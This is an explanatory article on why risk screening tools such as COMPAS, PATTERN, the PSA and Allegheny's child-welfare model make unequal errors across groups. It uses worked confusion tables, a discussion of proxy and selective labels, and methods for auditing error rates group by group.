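# Unequal errors in risk screening: why a tool fitted to one group misclassifies another, and how to test for it before deployment

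## What risk screening tools do and how their errors are counted

A risk screening tool is a points scale or statistical model that scores people for the chance of a future outcome, such as a missed court date, or a hidden one, such as a mistake in a benefit claim. Officials use the scores to decide whom to detain, investigate or help. *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026) traces the practice to the sociologist Ernest Burgess and his list of 21 factors, which several Illinois prisons adopted in the 1930s to predict who would succeed on parole.

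In many US courts, judges see scores from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. The PSA estimates the chances of a missed hearing, a new arrest, and a new arrest for violence. APPR's *How the PSA Works*, the tool's user guide, explains that each locality writes its own table matching scores to release conditions. The same score could therefore lead to release without conditions in one county and regular check-ins in another.

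The US Bureau of Prisons uses a tool called PATTERN to sort prisoners into four risk levels, and the level affects when some of them leave prison. Prisoners can earn time credits toward early release, but anyone rated medium or high risk has to petition the warden before the credits count, according to *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 GAO audit for Congress.

Child protection offices and benefit agencies use scores to decide whom to look into. Since August 2016, hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have seen a score when deciding whether a report of suspected abuse or neglect needs an investigation. The county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as support for their judgement. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) scores requests for an advance on a first payment of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, before paying them, using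 a system described in its *Universal Credit Advances Model*. DWP made 1.4 million such advances in 2024–25. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that by November 2026 the department was also testing a model that selects existing claims for review, with staff making every decision.

### From old cases to a flag

Developers start from past cases with recorded outcomes. For the PSA, they gathered 1.5 million cases from 2001 to 2011 from nearly 300 US jurisdictions and used about half, according to a factsheet from Stanford Law School (2019). They left out incomplete records and defendants who had stayed in jail, because those defendants could not have missed a hearing. They tried hundreds of factors and kept nine, among them age at arrest, earlier convictions and earlier missed hearings.

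Then come the weights. In logistic regression, the method behind the PSA, the estimated probability *p* of the outcome is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ))

where each *x* is a fact about the person (1 for a prior felony conviction, say, and 0 for none) and each *b* after the constant b₀ is the weight on that fact. A computer searches for the weights that make the total error over all the past cases as small as possible. The error for one case is −log *p* if the outcome happened and −log(1 − *p*) if it didn't, so a confident wrong estimate costs far more than a hesitant one.

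Every case counts equally in that total. If nine cases in ten come from one group, the computer can, without anyone intending it, lower the total by choosing weights that suit that group, even if they fit the remaining cases badly.

The PSA's developers converted their weights into odds ratios (how many times higher the odds of the outcome are when a fact is present) and rounded them into points to make scoring easier. The points for predicting a new arrest total between 0 and 13, which the tool converts to a scale of 1 to 6. In the development data, 10 percent of people with a score of 1 had a new arrest, as did 55 percent of those with a 6.

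A model usually performs better on the cases used to fit it than on new ones, so careful developers hold some cases back for testing. For the second version of the Allegheny tool, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, fitted the model on 32,224 records and tested it on another 13,577. They kept all the children named in one report in the same set. In the first version, siblings could appear in both sets, so the test records were not fully independent of the records used for fitting. They later acknowledged that this had inflated the first version's accuracy figures.

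Last, somebody sets a threshold, the score at or above which the tool flags a person. Allegheny's scores run from 1 to 20. If any child on a report scores above 17 and there is a child aged 16 or under, the county's default is to investigate, and a supervisor who disagrees must write down why. That rule applies to 24 percent of reports. The right threshold depends on how many needless investigations one would accept to find one case, and on how many investigators there are, so fitting the tool doesn't determine it.

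The models in use in 2026 range from sums that can be done by hand to machine learning. Burgess gave every factor the same weight, and some people still use his method. The PSA is a weighted points scale. PATTERN has 15 factors, 11 of which can change during a sentence, such as misconduct in prison. Allegheny's second version was built with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and reduces many of them to zero. LASSO kept 126 of 451 candidate variables. DWP's advances model is a machine learning classifier trained on labelled past cases.

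In 2023, Amsterdam piloted Smart Check, a tool to help caseworkers decide which welfare applications to investigate. The city wanted a model that showed staff which data had led to a flag. Lighthouse Reports identified the model as an explainable boosting machine, a type designed so that people can inspect how it reaches a prediction.

A tool's complexity doesn't determine whether its scoring is public. Anyone can look up the PSA's points, but the company behind COMPAS, a commercial tool used in US courts, does not disclose the specifics. A comparison by R Street Institute (2023) could therefore list only broad categories for COMPAS, such as criminal history, substance use and family.

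### Two ways to be wrong

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 300 have the outcome. The tool flags 350 people, and 210 of those have it. That leaves 140 false positives (people flagged who don't have the outcome), 90 false negatives (people with the outcome who weren't flagged) and 560 true negatives.

| | Has the outcome | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 210 | 140 | 350 |
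| Not flagged | 90 | 560 | 650 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of people in a group who have the outcome, however the tool classifies them. Here it is 300 out of 1,000, or 30 percent.

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the outcome who are flagged, here 140 out of 700, or 20 percent. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with the outcome who are not flagged, here 90 out of 300, or 30 percent. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, here 210 out of 350, or 60 percent. The remaining 40 percent is the false discovery rate.

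The false positive rate and the false discovery rate are easy to mix up because both have the same 140 people in the numerator. The false positive rate is the share of defendants who would have stayed out of trouble but were flagged, here 20 percent, while the false discovery rate is the share of flagged defendants who would have stayed out of trouble, here 40 percent. Anyone who quotes a tool's "error rate" without giving the denominator could mean either.

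The two errors usually harm different people. A false positive harms the person flagged. Examples in The Appeal's *Risk Assessment*, an explainer on criminal justice tools, include a job lost during needless detention and a higher chance of conviction afterwards. For an Amsterdam welfare applicant, a flag didn't mean automatic rejection, but investigators could ask for bank statements, call the person in and visit the home. A false negative usually harms someone else, such as the victim of a later crime or the taxpayer. The division is less clear in child protection, where a needless investigation can distress the same child whom a missed one would leave in danger.

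Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. Suppose the agency keeps the same model but raises the threshold until the tool flags only 200 people, of whom 140 have the outcome. The FPR falls from 20 to about 9 percent and the PPV rises to 70 percent, but the FNR rises from 30 to 53 percent.

The base rate matters just as much. If the FPR and FNR stay at the original 20 and 30 percent but only 50 of the 1,000 people have the outcome, the tool flags 35 of those 50 and 190 of the other 950, and the PPV falls to 16 percent. This is why a rare event can still be unlikely for someone rated "high risk." In the PSA's development data, a new violent arrest followed in only 11.1 percent of cases with the top violence score. The Appeal points out that fewer than 20 percent of people at the highest of the five levels in the federal courts' own pretrial tool get a new charge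 while on release. A judge might instead read those levels as five equal steps from 0 to 100 percent.

### What an overall figure can hide

Two further measures apply to the whole scale instead of one threshold. Calibration is how well scores match actual outcomes. About 30 percent of the people who get a score that stands for a 30 percent risk should have the outcome. The AUC (area under the curve) measures ranking, as the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

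The 1,000 people show how the AUC works if we treat the flag as a score with only two values. There are 300 × 700 = 210,000 ways to pair a person who has the outcome with one who doesn't. In 56 percent of the pairs, only the person with the outcome is flagged; in 6 percent, only the other person is; and in 38 percent, the two are tied. Counting each tie as half gives 56 + 19 = 75 percent, an AUC of 0.75.

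That sounds respectable. But now suppose that 100 of the 1,000 belong to a smaller group, with the same base rate as everyone else, and that the errors fall like this:

| | Everyone | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| With the outcome | 300 | 270 | 30 |
| Flagged, with the outcome | 210 | 189 | 21 |
| Flagged, without the outcome | 140 | 105 | 35 |
| FPR | 20% | 17% | 50% |
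| FNR | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| PPV | 60% | 64% | 38% |
| AUC of the flag | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The tool flags half of the people in the smaller group who don't have the outcome, three times the rate in the larger group. This barely changes the overall figures, because nine tenths of the people counted are in the larger group. Overall calibration can hide the same kind of problem. If nine in ten of the people with a predicted risk of 30 percent are in the larger group, and the outcome occurs in 32 percent of them and 12 percent of the rest, the average is 30 percent and the score looks perfectly calibrated.

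Real gaps can be much smaller. Vaithianathan and colleagues found that the Allegheny tool's AUC was 74.4 percent for Black children and 77.4 percent for non-Black children, against 76.0 percent overall. The confidence intervals barely overlap, so some of that difference could be due to chance. Because the AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, these figures don't measure how often the 17-point threshold wrongly flags children in either group.

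### Three meanings of "bias"

A higher average score for one group doesn't by itself show whether a tool is biased, although people call tools biased for that reason. If one group really does miss court twice as often as another, an accurate tool will score it higher. The gap could also come from a badly fitted model or from the records, since an arrest reflects where police patrol as well as what people do. In the invented example in the table above, the base rates are equal, so a real difference in behavior can't explain why the tool flags 56 percent of the smaller group and 33 percent of the larger one. An agency can't usually count on equal base rates.

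Other critics mean that the error rates differ between groups. Either one group is flagged more often among people without the outcome (a higher FPR), or one group is missed more often among people with it (a higher FNR). A tool satisfies equalized odds when the FPR and the FNR are each the same in every group. The tool here fails because the smaller group in the table has a much higher FPR than the larger one, although their FNRs are the same.

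Another possible complaint is that the same score means different things for different groups. A tool is calibrated within groups if people with a given score have the same observed outcome rate in every group. If the relation between score and outcome differs by group, which statisticians call differential prediction, the tool over- or underpredicts for at least one group. PATTERN's designers expected this for women and men because their risk factors differ, so they built separate models and cut points for each.

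Allegheny's hospital data hint at differential prediction by race. Vaithianathan and colleagues compared children after a high-risk report with children after other reports. Among non-Black children, the odds of a later hospital visit for injury were 1.89 times as high after a high-risk report, but among Black children they were only 1.41 times as high. A high score was thus a weaker predictor of later injury for Black children. This evidence is tentative because the team also tested a placebo outcome, cancer, which a tool for detecting maltreatment shouldn't predict, and found that non-Black children had 1.68 times the odds of cancer after a high-risk report. Other differences in which children go to that hospital may be affecting the comparison.

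A finding on one of these meanings doesn't settle the others. The PSA's researchers reported that defendants in each risk category failed at similar rates regardless of race or gender. That is evidence about what a score means, but it doesn't show whether false positive rates are equal. The two sides in the COMPAS dispute similarly argued about different measures. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) compared error rates, while the developer defended the meaning of its scores. When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect tool generally can't have both equal error rates and scores that mean the same thing for each group.

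A tool can burden one group more than others even if it doesn't use race, sex or nationality. This is called disparate impact, and DWP's advances model appears to be an example. The Independent Monitoring Authority, a British watchdog for the rights of EU citizens, examined classified details of the model, and IMA (2026) accepted that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in it. Government Transformation's *DWP turns to tech to tackle benefit fraud* reported that the department's own analysis found the model disproportionately referred older claimants and non-UK nationals for review. These findings can both be true, because any factor that is more common among non-UK nationals, and that the model treats as a sign of risk, will raise their scores even if the model doesn't use nationality.

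Finding out whether those extra referrals were errors requires outcomes by group. In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked DWP how many claims AI or machine learning models had referred for investigation and what share investigators upheld, with both figures broken down by protected characteristic (age, sex, race and so on). In its reply, published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department said it doesn't use such models to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation. It gave no rates for any group.

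## Checking what the tool was trained to predict

Even if DWP published its error rates for every group, readers would still need to know what it counted as an error. Nobody observes an incorrect benefit claim directly. An official investigates the claim and records a decision, and developers train a tool on those decisions. Each decision is a proxy label, a recorded event that stands in for whether the claim was actually incorrect.

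Tools that courts use to predict crime generally predict arrest, because nobody has a full record of who committed which crimes. *Bias In, Bias Out* (Mayson, 2019) cites FBI figures for 2017 showing that police cleared only 45.6 percent of violent offenses and 17.6 percent of property offenses by arrest. In child protection, a child's removal from home can be used as a proxy for maltreatment, and the labels used to train Amsterdam's Smart Check depended on caseworkers' judgement. A missed hearing is a more direct measure of the outcome being predicted, although jurisdictions define "failure to appear" differently.

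The choice of what to predict can greatly affect whom a tool selects. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes a 2019 study of a commercial algorithm that selected US patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted future health costs instead of medical need. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Because the algorithm predicted costs well, testing the accuracy of those predictions would not have revealed the problem.

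### Same behavior, different records

Suppose two groups of 400 people each leave jail, and half of each group commits a new offense. Police arrest only people who reoffended, but they patrol group A's neighborhoods more heavily, so they arrest 60 percent of the offenders in group A and 30 percent of those in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 400 | 400 |
| Commit a new offense | 200 | 200 |
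| Have a new arrest on record | 120 | 60 |
| Base rate in the records | 30% | 15% |

If the tool's inputs include neighborhood, or anything else that separates the groups, it will score people in group A at 30 percent and people in group B at 15 percent. With a threshold of 20 percent, it flags everyone in A and nobody in B, although the two groups are equally likely to offend. In the arrest records, 30 percent of the people scored at 30 percent have a new arrest, as do 15 percent of those scored at 15 percent, so the tool is perfectly calibrated within groups. Its error rates differ between the groups, but an analyst would probably attribute the difference to group A's higher base rate, which comes entirely from the policing.

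If the developers remove every input that separates the groups, the tool gives all 800 people the average score, 22.5 percent, and flags them all. This treats people with equal risk equally, but the tool now fails the test because its score overpredicts arrests in group B and underpredicts them in group A. Correcting this apparent fault would bring back the first tool. Collecting more of the same records wouldn't help, because every figure in the test depends on who got arrested.

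*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) calculates how many hidden reoffenders it would take to overturn a result for COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, where the scores pass a calibration test by race. For simplicity, the paper assumes that arrest records caught every Black reoffender but missed some white ones. Twenty hidden white reoffenders would be enough to make COMPAS fail the test if all of them had a score of 8 out of 10. The researchers also built a tool from Pennsylvania sentencing data that seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders. That gap could disappear if 6.9 percent of white reoffenders had escaped arrest. Both figures assume that the hidden cases fall where they would change the result most, so they show what the records can't rule out, not what probably happened.

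The same analysis weakens a common defense of COMPAS, that its unequal error rates only reflect unequal rates of reoffending. The researchers supposed that white defendants reoffended as often as Black defendants, but that the extra white reoffenders had not been caught. For most ways of distributing these uncaught reoffenders across the scores, the gaps in error rates were wider than in the arrest data. Each uncaught reoffender with a low score adds to the number of white defendants whom the tool wrongly rated low-risk.

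### When there is no outcome at all

A detained defendant can't miss a hearing, so the database has no outcome to compare with the score. Likewise, if a hotline worker screens out a report of abuse, there is no investigation that could lead to foster care. In both cases, an earlier decision determines whose outcomes anyone can observe, which researchers call the selective labels problem. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes two versions of this problem.

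In the paper's terms, the label of an unchecked benefit claim is hidden but exists, so an investigator could still find it. But a detained defendant had no chance to miss a hearing, so no later check can show whether they would have.

Developers usually drop people whose outcomes are unknown, as the PSA's developers did, or count them as if the predicted event didn't happen. Both choices can distort a comparison between groups. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 defendants, 300 of whom would miss court if released. Suppose also that judges notice things the database doesn't record, such as relatives in the courtroom, and are harsher on group B.

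| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would miss court if released | 300 | 300 |
| Detained | 100 | 400 |
| Detained, would have missed court (unknown) | 60 | 180 |
| Released | 900 | 600 |
| Released and missed court | 240 | 120 |
| Observed rate among the released | 27% | 20% |

Group B looks safer because judges released only its more reliable members. A tool fitted to these records would underestimate the risk for group B as a whole. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) states the problem in notation. The court wants P(Y = 1 | X), the chance of the outcome given the recorded facts X, but the model estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), where D = 1 means that a judge released the person.

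Counting missing outcomes as zero can push the error the other way. Suppose that 10 percent of benefit claims are wrong in each of two groups of 1,000, and that investigators check 400 random claims from the first group and 200 from the second. They find 40 wrong claims in the first and 20 in the second. If developers drop the unchecked claims, both groups correctly show a rate of 10 percent. If they count unchecked claims as correct, the rates are 4 and 2 percent, and the first group appears to have twice the error rate only because investigators checked it twice as often. *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), a statistical paper that shares its title with Mayson's article, identifies this coding choice as one way human bias gets into an algorithm. Another is training the algorithm to predict the human decision itself.

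### Partial remedies

One remedy uses the differences between lenient and strict judges. In New York City, bail cases are assigned to judges almost at random within a court and period, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, studied 595,186 cases and 268 judges. For each judge, they calculated the share of defendants released and how many of those missed court or were arrested again, separately by race. They then extended the trend across judges to a release rate of 100 percent, where no outcomes would be missing. They estimated that 34.6 percent of all white defendants and 43.6 percent of all Black defendants would miss court or be arrested again if released.

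They used the same method to test an algorithm they had trained on released defendants. It recommended release 7.9 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. An estimate from released defendants alone was 1.2 points lower, so the missing outcomes made little difference here. But New York's judges released 73 percent of defendants, and missing outcomes could make a larger difference where judges detain more people. The method also keeps the proxy label, which counts a new arrest as misconduct, so some of the 9-point difference between the groups could come from policing.

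When the outcome exists but nobody has checked it, an agency can check a random sample of the people it would normally leave alone. Checking more flagged cases can't replace this sample. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026), a mathematical paper on searching large collections, shows that labels from the selected items certify nothing about what the selection missed. Suppose a benefit office checks 300 of 10,000 unflagged claims at random and finds 6 wrong. That suggests about 200 of the 10,000 are wrong, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 70 to 430. To compare groups, the office would need a sample of about that size from each. The equivalent for bail would be releasing some defendants at random, which few courts would accept.

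An auditor who can't estimate the unknown outcomes of detained people can still calculate bounds on each group's true rate of missing court. In the bail example, group B's rate is 12 percent if none of its detained people would have missed court and 52 percent if all of them would have. The range for group A is 24 to 34 percent. The ranges overlap, so the auditor can't tell from the records which group is riskier. The ranges narrow to 27–32 percent for A and 20–36 percent for B if the auditor assumes that detained people are at least as likely to miss court as released people in the same group, but no more than three times as likely.

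*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops methods for cases like this, where judges acted on information missing from the data. One could instead make the stronger assumption that detained and released people with the same recorded facts would behave alike. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that this kind of assumption can give a single answer instead of a range. The assumption is hard to defend for bail because judges see and hear so much that nobody records.

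### A child-welfare model that predicted separation

In 2019 and 2020, the auditing organization Eticas audited a national child-welfare model in Latin America and found problems with both the label and the missing cases. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes the findings but does not name the country, for confidentiality reasons. The model uses 280 variables from seven administrative sources, including school and criminal records, in a dataset of 3.9 million children. Every month it produces lists for local childhood offices in pilot municipalities, with suggested alerts for children scoring in the top 5 percent.

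The model predicted whether a child would enter a protection program that separates the child from the family, though the government presented the score as the child's risk of vulnerability. The developers chose this label from five candidates because the model could predict it best. But many seriously harmed children are not separated from their families, because programs are full, a judge decides against it, or the agency never hears of them. The model therefore picks out children who resemble the agency's past cases. Children with a relative who had passed through the agency were almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk prediction. The model rated citizens high-risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children, many of whom lack a national identification number and are probably underrepresented in the data.

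The developers reported an AUC of 0.94, which measures only how well the model ranks children. At the threshold for alerts, the model flagged 73 percent of the separations. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the rarity of separation, about 3 in 1,000 children, inflates the 0.94. Strictly, the AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, but a model with a high AUC can still produce many false alarms when the outcome is rare. Among 100,000 children, these figures imply about 5,000 alerts and 300 separations, of which the model would flag 219. Only about 4 percent of alerts would precede a separation. Both the 0.94 and the 73 percent use separation as the outcome, so neither measures how many maltreated children the model identifies.

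Even those figures don't cover every child the model scores, because the developers excluded 16- and 17-year-olds and children without parental information from training and testing.

Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it, so outsiders can't check the findings. Eticas had also publicly criticized the system before auditing it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't know whether anyone adopted the recommendations, and they assume the system is still running.

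### Prediction from an unequal past

Mayson argues that choosing a better label won't solve the problem, because the problem lies in prediction itself, which she compares to a mirror held up to the past. If an event happened more often to Black people in the data, an accurate tool will predict it more often for Black people. Removing race from the inputs won't change that unless it also makes the tool less accurate. Returning to judges' intuition won't help either, because judges also reason from an unequal past, and less precisely.

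Her recommendation depends on why the past rates differ. Black and white Americans use marijuana at about the same rate, but police have arrested Black people for it far more often, so arrest records give a distorted picture of behavior. When records are distorted in this way, she recommends that agencies predict a different outcome, or stop predicting if no trustworthy one exists. Rates of some crimes may really differ between groups, which she attributes to segregation and deprivation, not to any innate tendency. A tool that ignored a real difference would miss more crimes against Black victims, since most crime is between people of the same race. In that case, she would keep the prediction but change how agencies respond to it, offering housing, treatment or work to people with high scores and reserving detention for acute threats. She admits that it may sometimes be impossible to tell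 which explanation is right.

Defenders of risk screening reply that some labels are much less distorted than others. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) singles out minor offenses such as drug crimes as a problem, and notes that many tools still predict any new arrest. Arrest for violence at first seems to be a better label, because police have less discretion over whether to make such an arrest and the racial makeup of the people they arrest roughly matches what victims report.

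Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, compared arrest rates by offender race in about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Police made an arrest in 56 percent of incidents with a white offender and 42 percent of those with a Black offender. The gap was wide for robbery (36 against 19 percent) and small for murder (73 against 67) and rape (27 against 25). This is the reverse of the marijuana pattern, so a tool trained on these arrests could understate the risk of Black offenders compared with white ones.

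Much of the gap came from geography. In Memphis, 26 percent of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54 percent in and around Nashville. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates, but Memphis accounted for 51 percent of Tennessee's cases with a Black offender and 5 percent of those with a white one. The data cover only incidents known to police, with one victim and one offender, so they can't show how unreported violence differs by race. They still give reason to doubt that arrests measure violence equally well everywhere.

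Reconviction, which the US Bureau of Prisons plans to use in place of rearrest, excludes arrests that didn't lead to a conviction, but it still misses crimes for which police arrested nobody. In the example of the two groups leaving jail, if courts convicted 80 percent of the people arrested in each group, the records would show 96 convictions in group A and 48 in group B, still two to one. Hospital treatment for injury is a useful outside check because it doesn't depend on a child protection agency's decisions. But many injuries have nothing to do with maltreatment, and Allegheny's odd result for cancer shows that differences in who uses a hospital can distort the comparison.

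A narrower label also leaves fewer cases to learn from. Mayson reports that Pennsylvania's sentencing commission tried to predict violence and concluded that it couldn't do so accurately enough to justify giving judges the scores. She thinks an agency in that position should accept the limit instead of switching to predicting any arrest because that is easier.

### Questions to ask about a label

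Ragnedda and Ruiu want every audit to identify who chose the target, what alternatives they considered, and why the proxy represents the underlying goal. An auditor can make that more specific:

- Which database field is the label, and what period does it cover? "Rearrest" could mean any arrest within six months or a felony arrest within three years.
- Who has to act before the event enters the records? A child's removal may need a neighbor's call, a hotline worker's decision and a judge's order, and groups can be treated differently at each step.
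- How many people in each group have no outcome, and did the developers drop them or count them as zero?
- Could the agency's response have changed the outcome? *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) warns that many prediction methods wrongly assume it couldn't. If a family gets help after a high score and avoids a removal, a correct warning will look like a false positive.
- Which other labels did the developers try, and how do the scores for each group change under them? "It was the easiest to predict" is a poor reason for a choice.
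- How many hidden cases would reverse the main finding, and is there any source outside the agency's control that could show whether they exist?

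## Measuring error rates group by group

Once an auditor has chosen a label, the basic test is to fill in the table of flags and outcomes separately for each group and compare the FPRs, FNRs and PPVs. The arithmetic is easy, and most arguments are about what went into the counts and how much a gap means when one group is small.

### COMPAS in Broward County

The best-known tables of this kind come from *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the account of its methods that ProPublica published with *Machine Bias* in 2016. *Machine Bias*, by Angwin and colleagues, opens with two thefts. COMPAS gave an 18-year-old Black woman a score of 8, and she faced no new charges, while a 41-year-old white man with armed robbery convictions received a 3 and later stole thousands of dollars' worth of electronics. Any imperfect tool makes some mistakes like these in every group, so the case against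 COMPAS depends on how often it made them in each group.

The reporters chose Broward County because it is large, uses COMPAS in pretrial release decisions and is in a state with strong open-records laws. They obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed there in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, and searched the county's criminal records for them by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism, but not traffic tickets or arrests for missing a court date. They then dropped people with less than two years of information, which left 7,214.

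COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. Northpointe, the tool's developer, labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica treated medium and high scores as a flag because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies take more interest in them.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
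| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| FPR | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| FNR | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| PPV | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Among people who had no new arrest, COMPAS flagged Black defendants nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among people who were arrested again, it failed to flag white defendants far more often than Black defendants. Overall accuracy would have hidden most of this difference, since COMPAS correctly classified 64 percent of Black defendants and 67 percent of white defendants.

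The size of the gap depends on the threshold. When ProPublica counted only high scores as flags, the FPRs fell to 16 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants. The gap shrank from 21 percentage points to 11, but the ratio grew from about two to about three. The same change of threshold can therefore look like an improvement if an auditor reports only the difference, or a setback if the auditor reports only the ratio.

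Subtracting Black and white defendants from ProPublica's totals leaves 1,064 Hispanic, Asian, Native American and other defendants. Their combined false positive rate was 19 percent and their combined false negative rate was 58 percent, but these figures don't show the error rates for any one of these groups. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019), a study of pretrial defendants scored on a widely used tool, focused on Hispanic defendants because so little earlier research had covered them.

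According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Northpointe replied that similar proportions of each group reoffended among the people labelled high-risk. The bottom row of the table shows this. Corbett-Davies and his colleagues (2016), writing in the Washington Post, found that the proportions were also similar at each of the ten score levels. Both sides' figures can be right because the groups' base rates differ.

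ProPublica tried to show that the scores themselves worked differently by race. High-scoring white defendants were 3.61 times as likely to reoffend as low-scoring white defendants, while the ratio for Black defendants was 2.99. This evidence is weak because the difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and because low-scoring Black defendants were rearrested more often than low-scoring white defendants (35 against 29 percent), which by itself lowers the ratio for Black defendants.

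### How well the Broward figures hold up

ProPublica checked a random sample of 400 cases and found name-matching errors in 3.75 percent. Suppose that the same share of Black defendants, about 139 people, had a new arrest that the reporters missed, and that all 139 were in the "flagged, no new arrest" cell. Correcting the table would lower the false positive rate for Black defendants from 45 to 40 percent, still far above the rate for white defendants.

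A more serious problem is a mistake in the two-year datasets, which many other researchers have used. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found it by plotting defendants by the date of their COMPAS screening. The criminal records ended on April 1, 2016, so someone screened in late 2014 could already have a new arrest on record but could not yet have completed two years without one. If an analyst keeps the people screened late who had an arrest and drops those who didn't, the base rate and PPV come out too high. The FPR and FNR are less affected because each uses only people with the same outcome.

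Other criticisms concern what the data can represent. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) uses the same records to study how long people went before a new arrest, and cautions that one Florida county may not resemble places with different criminal justice practices. *Differential Adjusted Parity for Learning Fair Representations* (2025) notes that the dataset has been heavily criticized for measurement errors and for its distance from real criminal justice outcomes, but still uses it, as many other papers do.

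Other models fitted to the same records show a similar error pattern, which suggests that it is not peculiar to COMPAS. Farič and Bratko (2025), in *Machine Bias: New Experiments with COMPAS Data*, trained several simple models on 80 percent of the Black and white defendants and tested them on the rest, repeating this ten times. A logistic regression using six facts, none of them race, was right 67.2 percent of the time. Its FPR was 29.0 percent for Black defendants and 15.1 percent for white defendants, and its FNR was 36.7 percent for Black defendants and 61.7 percent for white defendants. Adding race changed little. A decision tree that used only age band and number of prior offenses was right 66.8 percent of the time, again with more false positives among Black defendants and more false negatives among white ones. Untrained people in an earlier experiment showed the same pattern and were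 right 67.0 percent of the time, without knowing anyone's race.

Farič and Bratko suggest that COMPAS "may be wrongfully vilified," and their results make it unlikely that the company's secret formula causes the pattern. But the models and the people were all tested on the same arrest records, so their agreement doesn't show that the records are right or the errors harmless. The regression's lower FPRs don't show that it is fairer either, because it flagged fewer people and so missed more in both groups.

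### PATTERN in the federal prisons

The government itself publishes the tables for PATTERN. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (August 2024) covers 40,293 people (35,136 men and 5,157 women) released from federal prison in fiscal 2019. PATTERN wasn't in use yet, so the researchers calculated scores from old records. This is an advantage because the scores can't have changed how prison staff treated anyone. "General recidivism" means any new arrest, apart from most traffic offenses, or a return to federal prison, in either case within three years. A medium or high risk level counts as a flag.

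These are the results for men on the general recidivism scale:

| | Men | Base rate | PPV | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10,869 | 43% | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Black | 14,750 | 50% | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Hispanic | 7,514 | 42% | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Native American | 1,421 | 72% | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Asian | 582 | 28% | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.37 |

The FPRs and FNRs for Black and white men in the federal data look much like those in Broward County, but the PPVs differ. In Broward, flagged Black defendants reoffended slightly more often than flagged white defendants. In the federal data, flagged Black men reoffended less often than flagged white men (66 percent versus 72 percent), even though Black men had a higher base rate. Northpointe's defense of COMPAS would therefore not work for PATTERN.

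Black and Native American men have the same FPR, 0.41, but the tool errs in opposite directions for them. To see this, the researchers fitted a regression that predicts recidivism from both the score and the person's group:

log-odds of recidivism = b₀ + b₁ × score + b₂ × group

If a score means the same thing for every group, knowing a person's group doesn't improve the prediction, and b₂ is zero. A negative b₂ means that the group recidivates less than white people with the same score, so the tool overpredicts for it. At the same score, Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely than white men to recidivate, Hispanic men 4.3 points less likely, and Asian men 9.3 points less likely. Native American men were 12.5 points more likely. They had a high false positive rate, but they also had a base rate of 72 percent, and more than half of those whom PATTERN rated minimum or low risk recidivated.

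Women's results were similar. PATTERN overpredicted by 7.9 points for Black women, up from 6.9 points among women released a year earlier, and underpredicted by 11.1 points for Native American women. On the separate scale for violence, however, PATTERN underpredicted for Black men relative to white men. Black men were 4.9 points more likely than white men with the same score to have a new violent arrest.

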